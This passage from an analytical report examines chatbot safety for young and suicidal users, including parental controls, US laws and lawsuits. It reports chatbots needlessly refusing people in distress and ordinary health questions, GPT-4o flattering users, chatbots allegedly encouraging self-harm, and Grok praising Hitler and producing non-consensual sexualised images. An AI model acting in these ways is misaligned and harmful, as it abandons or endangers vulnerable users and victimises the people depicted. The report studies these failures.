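The controls can fail even when a parent has set everything up and the teenager isn't trying to get around them. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, the account moves to the adult version, which ends the link to the parent, stops the alerts and switches off the teenage protections. OpenAI notifies the parent. But according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can correct the mistake, by verifying their age. The parent may then have to link the accounts again.

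The safeguards for minors are therefore less independent than they appear. If the filter misses something, an alert may still catch it, but a single wrong age estimate can remove the filter, the alert and the parent's settings together. OpenAI could easily reduce this risk by keeping a linked account in the teenage version until the parent or an identity check confirms that the user is an adult. Some 18-year-olds would wait a little longer for the adult version, but that seems a small drawback.

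Alerts also depend on a classifier detecting the danger. If it misses a teenager's indirect remarks, reviewers never see them. After a family links its accounts, OpenAI may need a few hours before it can send any alerts.

### Privacy and unsafe homes

Alerts depend on a parent who will help. An alert may make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from violence at home, or who expects to be thrown out for being gay. Even the possibility of an alert may do harm, because a teenager who knows that a parent could find out may say nothing to the chatbot and may have nobody else to tell.

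OpenAI tries to protect teenagers by sharing very little with parents. Its alerts include no messages, so they don't reveal what a teenager said about a parent or about their sexuality. A trained person checks each self-harm concern before an alert is sent. Teenagers must agree to link their account with a parent's and can unlink it at any time. These limits protect privacy fairly well, but they are weaker on safety. A violent parent would still learn from an alert that their child has been talking about self-harm, and would be notified if the child unlinked the account. Reviewers might see signs of abuse in the conversation, but OpenAI's help page lists no exception that would let them withhold the alert.

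Parents, on the other hand, can object that a vague message about a safety concern gives them too little to act on. A mother can't tell from it whether her son made one bleak remark or has been planning his death for a month. I expect most families to be better off with the alert, since most parents want to help and can act in ways a chatbot can't. But a company that sends alerts should also give teenagers from dangerous homes a route to another adult, as Trusted Contact already does for adults.

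Age checks raise a separate privacy problem because they affect everyone. OpenAI has to analyse adults' habits to find minors, and an adult mistaken for a minor has to give another company a selfie or an ID to correct the error. Persona's seven-day limit reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had breached one of its suppliers and might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. OpenAI's users can avoid this risk by staying in the teenage version, which still answers most ordinary questions.

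### The laws of 2025 and the bill that Newsom vetoed

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, before any comparable law in California. It requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal remarks and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The law covers adults as well as minors. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

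California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because a chatbot need not be marketed as a companion to qualify.

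California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarises the duties under SB 243. For users of any age, operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also do the following:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI;
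- remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report yearly to California's Office of Suicide Prevention.

These requirements are modest. ChatGPT gave crisis numbers to suicidal users long before the law. A boy whose parents say he was using ChatGPT for almost four hours a day would have seen a three-hourly reminder at most once a day. The rules for minors also apply only when the operator "knows" the user's age, so a company could avoid them by not finding out. Less than two weeks after SB 243 took effect, a state Senate committee was considering a bill to strengthen it, according to the California Senate Judiciary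 Committee's *SB 300* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the much stricter AB 1064 within hours of signing SB 243. The vetoed bill would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products entirely.

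That worry was reasonable. Even the best chatbots in Liao and colleagues' later tests sometimes gave harmful replies, so under a strict reading none would have passed. Supporters of the bill could reply that no chatbot should then be available to children. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, compares chatbots with cribs and car seats, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Companies have to design those to be safe, she argues, while "we've allowed technology to be handed to our children". The comparison is limited because a crib has one purpose and its maker can test it for every likely use, whereas nobody can test a chatbot on everything a teenager might write.

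### The federal inquiry and a proposed ban

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

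The inquiry was still open in January 2026, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*. A study of this kind normally ends in a report, although the commission can later use what it learns to bring a case. Its earlier study of how social media companies use personal data began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

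In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. About a week later, OpenAI released its own proposals for teenage safety standards, which Axios described in *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) as an attempt to get ahead of criticism and shape the rules. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI was supporting a California bill "in the absence of federal action" (O'Leary, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, 2026).

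### Adam's Law

That bill was SB 1119. Early in 2026, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, to propose a California ballot measure regulating chatbots. They dropped it after child safety groups criticised both the proposal and the attempt to bypass the legislature. Legislators then built on its framework in SB 1119. The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, although business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was made less prescriptive. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine.

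The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties begin on 1 July. It replaces SB 243's rules for known minors, so operators can no longer avoid these duties by not knowing a user's age. They must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Operators that allow children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law will also impose time limits on minors. A June version set these at one hour per conversation and two hours a day.

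Accounts of the law differ on whether a company must alert parents. Lecher writes that it must do so if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong, whose reading is more detailed, write that an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat can either tell a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The June version of the bill required an alert to a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk. If Eichen and Leong are right, legislators weakened this requirement before the bill passed. The choice leaves room to protect a teenager whose home is unsafe, but it also lets a company comply with this part of the law by providing a phone number, which is roughly what ChatGPT had already given Adam.

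Adam's Law also requires operators to turn off memory between conversations by default for children. ChatGPT's parental controls currently leave it on in most places. O'Leary argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently, and says that legislators tried to preserve responsible uses of it. Her argument is reasonable, but memory can also deepen the attachment that the law is meant to prevent. A sensible compromise would let ChatGPT store warning signs but not other details of a teenager's private life, much as its safety summaries already do.

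An operator that identifies minors and keeps them out avoids nearly all of these duties, and only has to check ages and publish how it does so. OpenAI can afford risk assessments and audits, but a small company may find it cheaper to ban teenagers, as Character.AI did. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained that the bill would cost them disproportionately. So the law may lead some companies to ban minors, the outcome Newsom feared from AB 1064, and leave teenagers with the few large chatbots whose makers can pay for compliance.

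The effect of these rules will again depend mostly on how well the age checks work. Under a separate California law, phones and computers must ask for a user's age during setup and pass the age bracket to apps, which are then legally treated as knowing the user's age. The bracket will be wrong whenever somebody enters a false age or a child borrows a parent's phone. In May 2026, California's attorney general proposed standards for checking the age of people who use a chatbot in a web browser, and is due to finalise them by the end of the year. The draft allows facial age estimates, government ID and cryptographic methods that confirm whether somebody is a minor without revealing anything else about them. It does not allow a date of birth that the user types in. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimates for any conversational AI service open to the public, and draft regulations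 published there in August suggest that largely the same methods will satisfy both states.

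## How much harm can be put down to looser defaults, and what does strictness cost?

A looser default caused a harm only if the earlier default would have produced a different answer and that answer would have led to a better outcome. Both conditions concern events that never happened. There is good evidence that Grok's antisemitic posts meet them, but very little that the suicides do.

### Sorting the episodes

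| Episode | Situation | What must be true for looser limits to have caused it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | Never strict | Ordinary limits for minors would have kept him from depending on a character, and he would have lived | Disputed; the case settled |
| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | Partly a loosened rule, partly a rule not followed | ChatGPT would otherwise have ended the conversations, and he would then have been safer | Disputed |
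| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Rule not followed | The new training rewards count as a looser default, although the written rule stayed the same | Strong for the flattery, weak for any injury |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Never strict, then loosened further | With its earlier instructions, Grok would have refused or given a dull answer | Strong |
| Meta's rules on romantic chats with children, August 2025 | Never strict | A written ban would have changed how the chatbots behaved | Meta confirmed the rules; their effect is unknown |

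Harm is easiest to attribute to Grok because its posts were themselves harmful, regardless of what readers did next. Grok's private tab also seems to have worked normally while the public account praised Hitler, which provides a rough control group. It is less clear that xAI's deliberate loosening was responsible, since the company blames old instructions that were restored by accident.

OpenAI's February 2025 revision of its Model Spec is harder to connect with any of these harms than the other loosenings are. GPT-4o's flattery broke a rule that OpenAI had kept in the revision. Sewell Setzer, who had used another company's chatbot, died a year before the revision.

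One complaint from Adam Raine's parents, about the instruction to stay in the conversation, concerns a loosened rule. An earlier ChatGPT might well have flatly refused to answer him, but nobody knows what he would have done then. He might have confided in his brother, found the same information elsewhere, or felt rejected and told no one. His parents also complain about information on suicide methods, but OpenAI's rules already banned such help, so it is not clear that stricter wording would have made a difference. The Raines could still win on this point, since a company can be at fault for enforcing a good rule badly.

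Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT to respond better to distress. If his father's allegations are true, the tightened version failed too.

News reports can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicides. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. Those beliefs may be wrong, and reporters are far more likely to hear about someone who died after months of chatting than about someone who recovered.

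A company could get better evidence from its own product. If OpenAI chose the users for early trials of new models at random, it could compare how often they and users of the old version showed signs of crisis over the following months. Deaths are too rare for such a comparison, and OpenAI usually wouldn't learn of them, but a higher rate of suicidal messages among users of the new model would be a serious warning.

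### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap.

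Multiplying the weekly figure of 1.2 million by 52 to get a yearly total would also be a mistake, because many of the same people presumably come back each week. OpenAI says its estimates are initial and may change materially as its methods improve.

The count can't show how many deaths ChatGPT has caused or prevented. Most of these people probably had suicidal thoughts before they opened the app. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023. About 49,000 people in the country died by suicide that year, according to Cantor and colleagues, or roughly one for every 260 adults who considered it. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them, whether it helps them, harms them or makes no difference.

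Suppose that 3,000 (an invented figure) of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate would die by suicide within a year if chatbots didn't exist. If talking to ChatGPT raised or lowered the group's risk by a tenth, it would cause or prevent 300 deaths, but OpenAI's estimate would be 1.2 million either way. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot, and nobody seems to have done this for suicide.

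### Why most alerts would be false

If ChatGPT stepped in every time a detector flagged a user as at risk, it would usually be responding to a false alarm, because such cases are rare. That rarity also makes bad answers hard to measure. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

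Take a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, in line with OpenAI's 0.15%. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (Both of these figures are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

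Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts are correct, or about 12%. With 800 million users, the same detector would produce about nine million alerts a week, eight million of them false, and still miss 120,000 people in danger. No small team could review that many alerts, so a company that wants a person to check each one has to set its detector to flag far fewer users, which will usually mean missing more of those in danger.

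Cutting false alarms would make the detector's alerts much more reliable. If it wrongly flagged only one person in a thousand and still caught 90% of those at risk, about 57% of its alerts would be right.

### When a chatbot should intervene

An alert that is right 12% of the time may still be worth acting on, depending on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

Let *p* be the probability that a user is in danger. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is intervening with somebody who is fine, and M the cost of a miss, which is doing nothing for somebody who is in danger. If the chatbot intervenes, it makes a mistake only when the user is fine, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × M. Intervening is better when

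*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F, which rearranges to *p* > F/(F + M).

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The table shows the threshold at different ratios, and whether a chatbot should act on a flagged user from the example, whose risk is about 12%.

| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Intervene above | Act on a flagged user? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | No |
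| 5 times | 17% | No |
| 9 times | 10% | Yes |
| 99 times | 1% | Yes |
| 999 times | 0.1% | Yes |

In this example, the break-even point is where a miss is about 7.4 times as bad as a false alarm, because there are 7.4 false alarms for every correct one. Under the last row's threshold of 0.1%, a chatbot without a detector should show a crisis message to everybody, because an average user's risk is 0.15%.

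Intervening does not always work, though the formula so far assumes it does. If it averts the harm in only a fraction *e* of cases, the threshold becomes F/(F + *e*M). When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1% if the intervention always works, about 9% if it works one time in ten, and about 50% if it works one time in a hundred. The chatbot should never use an intervention that makes suicidal people worse, so such an intervention has no threshold. Whether a flat refusal helps or hurts somebody in distress therefore matters as much as how accurately the chatbot detects that distress.

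F and M also depend on what the chatbot does, so a single refusal threshold for every response makes little sense. Showing a phone number to an adult who is fine does little harm. Alerting a violent parent or sending the police to the wrong house can do a great deal of harm, so these steps need a much higher probability of danger.

Better data can improve the estimates of *p* and of how well an intervention works, but how many people a company may patronise, embarrass or report to their families in order to reach one person in danger is a value judgement. A company makes that judgement whenever it chooses a threshold, even if nobody writes the numbers down. If it acts only when it is at least 90% sure that a user is in danger, it is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, which few people would defend if the response were just to show a crisis number. This reasoning can't be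 applied directly to the scores in the Raines' complaint, because a classifier's confidence that a message mentions self-harm isn't the probability that its writer is in danger.

### Evidence that chatbots help

The harm done by strictness depends partly on how much good the conversations do. Ajmani and colleagues, several of whom work for Microsoft, surveyed 53 American adults in May and June 2025 who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 60% took a step that research supports: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" to the next morning, when they could call their therapist.

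About a third of the respondents had used a chatbot because they feared people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to be a burden. A chatbot that immediately refers these users to other people sends them to what they were avoiding. None of the 53 contacted a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one.

These results provide little evidence about suicide in particular, because only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts. Respondents volunteered through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and the survey couldn't include people whose crisis ended in death.

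Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports on a larger British poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, conducted in October and November 2025. Of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health, 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. In the same group, 21% said they had received useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, and 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide. Subtracting the harm figures from the help figures would not measure the net effect, because the same person could report both and a "potential crisis" may be much milder than suicidal thoughts.

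Teenagers' reports are more alarming. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teenagers reported this more often. Without transcripts, nobody can tell how many of the chatbots urged self-harm and how many just answered clumsily, but even if only a small fraction of the 14.7% were urged to harm themselves, that would still be many children.

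The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. It also cites a test in which none of 29 chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. Both findings could be true, because companionship can relieve a lonely person's despair even if the chatbot would handle an emergency badly.

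Trials offer better evidence about depression. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, on 210 adults. About half used it and the rest were on a waiting list. Among the users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Therabot did not cause all of that improvement, because depression often lifts somewhat without treatment.

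A trial by Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, bears more directly on ChatGPT. They randomly assigned adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks, and 147 people took part. In an exploratory comparison, the ChatGPT group improved by 0.44 standard deviations more than the group with no chatbot on one of two depression scales. ChatGPT had no significant effect on the other depression scale, anxiety or wellbeing.

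The trial ran between November 2024 and February 2025, when ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Adam Raine was talking to it about suicide. The version his parents blame may therefore have modestly helped a group of adults, none of whom was in psychiatric treatment. A product can help many people a little and seriously harm a few, and a small trial is likely to detect only the benefit. No safety incidents came to light among the 60 people in the ChatGPT group, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

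Other trials had similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 people and found that therapy chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. It found no effect on anxiety across eight studies.

However, these benefits are a reason against strictness only if a stricter chatbot wouldn't provide them. The therapy app in Kuta and colleagues' trial automatically sent users to a helpline when they mentioned suicide or self-harm, and it reduced depression about as much as ChatGPT did. But only 39% of its users finished all the sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. A safeguard can't protect people who have stopped using the app, though the helpline feature may have had nothing to do with the lower completion rate.

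### Where people go when a chatbot turns them away

Refusals can do harm because not everyone a chatbot turns away will see a doctor instead. The Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026) reports that only about half of people in England with common mental health problems are receiving treatment. *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) reports that demand for mental health services there has risen by 21% since 2016.

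The closest thing to an experiment came in January 2026, when the developer of the mental health chatbot Ash withdrew it from the United Kingdom because it was unclear how regulators would classify it. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) asked former users where they had mainly turned for support since. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were the most common answer, at 27.1%, while 26.0% had sought no support. A further 8.1% relied mainly on a private therapist and 4.9% on the National Health Service. About 60% said their access to support had got worse.

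Most of the survey's authors work for Ash's developer, which would like to sell the app in Britain again, and only 5.3% of the people they invited responded. Respondents had used the app more than non-respondents, and probably missed it more. The survey is still a useful warning against assuming that removing a chatbot sends its users to a professional. Many of Ash's users seem to have moved to another chatbot, without the safeguards that Ash's developer had built for this use.

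Chatbots may also keep people away from available professionals. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of American adults under 50, about one in four people who used AI said they had sought human counselling less since they started using it. They may have felt better, saved money or put off help they needed. These explanations have very different implications for how strict a chatbot should be.

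Evidence that refusals directly harm people is thin. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (Lindo, 2026) examined the records of 28 patients with anxiety, depression or stress at a Nigerian clinic. Three said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot's replies made them feel rejected or dismissed. With so few patients and no comparison group, the audit can't show that the replies caused this. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents described a milder reaction. They became more upset as the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

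The wording of a refusal may matter too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how chatbots phrase refusals, found that refusals about suicide and self-harm contained more empathy and more apologies than those on any other subject. It still recommends more compassion and less judgement, because people with suicidal thoughts may already feel ashamed.

### How often chatbots refuse people who need an answer

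In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts that mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to engage, only referred the person elsewhere or said something generic. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4% of posts, depending on where the posts came from. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 18.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five models almost never refused. Most of the people who wrote the posts were describing distress, which calls for a reply even when a request for dangerous information would not.

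False refusals can also come from the safeguards that companies add around a model. Cantor and colleagues' test of 30 questions included four that only ask for help, either for the user or for a suicidal friend. The five chatbots answered these directly 99.7% of the time through the programming interface, but 85.8% of the time in the public apps. Grok accounted for nearly 90% of the difference. Its app never directly answered requests for advice, and it directly answered requests for good online resources only 53 times out of 100.

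xAI marketed its chatbot as willing to answer "spicy questions", yet it was the strictest of the five with people asking for help. A chatbot can be strict about suicide even if it is loose about politics, so a company's general reputation is a poor guide to how its chatbot handles either subject.

Strict safeguards can also block answers to ordinary health questions. One question in the test asked how to get a prescription medicine, and a direct answer could simply tell the user to see a doctor. The Claude and Gemini apps always answered it, while ChatGPT's app did so 49 times out of 100 and Meta's 13 times. The clinicians had rated the risk of answering as medium, so some of this caution is defensible, but a patient with a legitimate need who got no answer would not have been told to see a doctor.

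Low rates of false refusal are possible. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports that the Claude models of late 2025 refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide, such as questions about prevention research, and responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of clearly dangerous ones. Both figures come from single messages that Anthropic wrote itself. In conversations of several turns, its two larger models responded appropriately in 86% and 78% of scenarios. A failure could be saying too much or refusing too much, and Anthropic doesn't say which was more common.

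OpenAI did not publish a rate of needless refusals with its October 2025 update. Its safety scores count only forbidden content, so a model that refused every request could have scored 100%. The scores therefore measure the benefit of extra caution but not any needless refusals that came with it.

Goel and colleagues' results suggest that much of the harm from strictness could be avoided, though not by loosening alone. They used another model to check each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information. When they told the models which signs of suicide risk or self-harm a post contained, refusals fell, but the replies didn't become safer. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, Llama's refusals dropped from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Many of the new faults across the models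 were inaccuracies, such as suggesting support services that weren't credible or relevant.

The researchers then gave the models a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging distress, asking about immediate safety and suggesting help that fits the level of danger. Faulty replies became significantly less common in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often now did so less. When the models had both the protocol and the information about each post, only 1.9% to 3.3% of their replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. But the same research group had designed the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so the models were partly following instructions that matched the test. Each test also ended after one reply, so the results don't cover long conversations, where safeguards have been weakest.

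## Why did tightening come only after public harm, and what was loosened again?

Most safeguards that companies have added since 2025 followed a scandal or a lawsuit, although someone had usually noticed the problem earlier. The table gives the dates for the episodes described so far and for a later one, in which X users used Grok to undress people in photographs.

| Episode | Earlier warning | Harm becomes public | Tightening | Warning to publicity | Publicity to tightening |
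|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and minors | 2020: OpenAI staff worry about people who depend on Replika, a companion app | October 2024: Megan Garcia sues | 29 October 2025: Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | About 4 years | About 12 months |
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 2025: OpenAI's testers think the update feels off | 25 April 2025: users complain | 27 April 2025: OpenAI edits the system prompt | Days or weeks | 2 days |
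| Adam Raine's death | March 2025: a study links heavy use to worse outcomes | 26 August 2025: his parents sue | 29 September 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls | 5 months | 34 days |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | February 2025: an unapproved prompt edit goes live | 8 July 2025 | 8 July 2025: xAI switches the account off | 4½ months | Hours |
| Grok's sexualised images | 14 August 2025: consumer groups ask for an investigation | End of December 2025 | 9 January 2026: xAI limits the feature to paying users | 4½ months | Under 2 weeks |

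Some of these warnings were much more specific than others. The 2020 warning was about another company's app. The February edit, which an xAI cofounder blamed on a former OpenAI employee (Fortune, 2025), showed only that someone could change Grok's instructions without approval. The August letter warned of almost exactly what happened four months later.

Once harm was public, how quickly companies responded depended largely on which safeguard had to change, because editing a prompt is much faster than building parental controls. That difference doesn't excuse the whole year before Character.AI's ban, although the company had made smaller changes by then.

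The table also exaggerates the pattern because it leaves out risks that companies fixed quietly. OpenAI stopped working with Replika and in 2021 barred developers from using its models for adult content, without waiting for a lawsuit. It also released GPT-5, which flattered users less than GPT-4o did, almost three weeks before the Raines sued. But by then the April update had already embarrassed the company, and users' disturbing conversations were in the news.

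### Grok's sexualised images

In the summer of 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025) asked American law enforcers to investigate whether Grok Imagine broke the laws on intimate images made without consent. Grok Imagine was then part of a separate app, so using photos of real people was somewhat awkward. In late December xAI removed that obstacle by adding an "edit image" button to X. Anyone could now tell Grok to undress a person in a posted photo, and Grok would publish the result.

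The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, The Decoder reports. The figure for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and the AI-assisted sorting adds further error. The estimate doesn't show how many of the adults were real people who hadn't consented, though even a small fraction of 3 million would mean a great many victims.

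Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management about sexual images of children and celebrities before the public harm. The Washington Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for the article. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. X's usual filter for child abuse material compares uploads with a database of known images, so it couldn't recognise new ones made by Grok.

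Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He also said that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that when hostile prompts occasionally produce something unexpected, xAI fixes the bug immediately. Occasional bugs could explain a few shocking pictures, but not millions of images that users got by asking. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, called the affair the result of "foreseeable and purposeful choices". He is right at least about the button, because xAI added it after the August warning.

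xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav. Critics said the first step merely charged for the abuse. The second applied only where such images are illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear the next morning, and that the restrictions covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant on X. The Washington Post found that American users could still make revealing images of real people in the Grok app.

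Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-generated images in June 2026, after the scandal had faded (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). That month Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI over images that users had made of her after she criticised Musk and Grok. In July she asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). Such an order would make it harder for xAI to loosen the limit once attention moved on.

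### Learning from use

OpenAI defends what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models, watching how people use them and adjusting the rules. It argues mainly that some situations come up only when huge numbers of people use a model, so no amount of prior training or testing will cover them. Altman reasons similarly when he says OpenAI made ChatGPT strict while it dealt with mental health risks and can relax the restrictions now that it has better tools.

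The best evidence for this policy is OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotions, which it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. They were looking into a humanlike voice feature, but the voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A company that had set its limits by intuition might have restricted the voice and left text chats alone. (The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the distress, since unhappy people may simply chat more.)

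OpenAI did little with this result at first. The safety researchers proposed suggesting a break to people in very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea lapsed for months until the company heard how badly some users had been affected.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress. A company can't learn much from deployment about a harm it isn't looking for. The Raines, however, allege that a classifier had been scoring their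 son's messages for self-harm all along. Both accounts can be true if nobody was reading the scores.

xAI's own workers had seen requests to misuse Grok's image tool before its images harmed millions of people, so the need to learn from use is a poor explanation for why the company tightened safeguards only afterward.

### Harm that looks like satisfaction

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The senders weren't complaining, and a company that counts complaints can mistake a user who is losing touch with reality for an unusually satisfied one.

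Trials of new versions have a similar blind spot. Suppose an update doubles a severe harm from one user in 100,000 each week to two, and a company tries the update on 50,000 people. It should expect one case instead of half a case, and can't tell that difference from luck. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week that April, the same update would harm 5,000 more people a week. If the update also raised complaints about refusals from 1% of users to 2%, the trial would produce 500 extra complaints, which nobody could miss. (All the rates are invented.)

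OpenAI's handling of two versions of GPT-4o fits this explanation well. After users mocked the flattery of the April update, known internally as HH, OpenAI withdrew it within four days and went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was less flattering, but Altman then admitted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG as the default anyway because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding.

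GG was also the default for roughly the last two weeks of Adam Raine's life, so Altman's admission may apply to the version Raine was using. It can't explain the conversations about suicide methods that his parents date to January.

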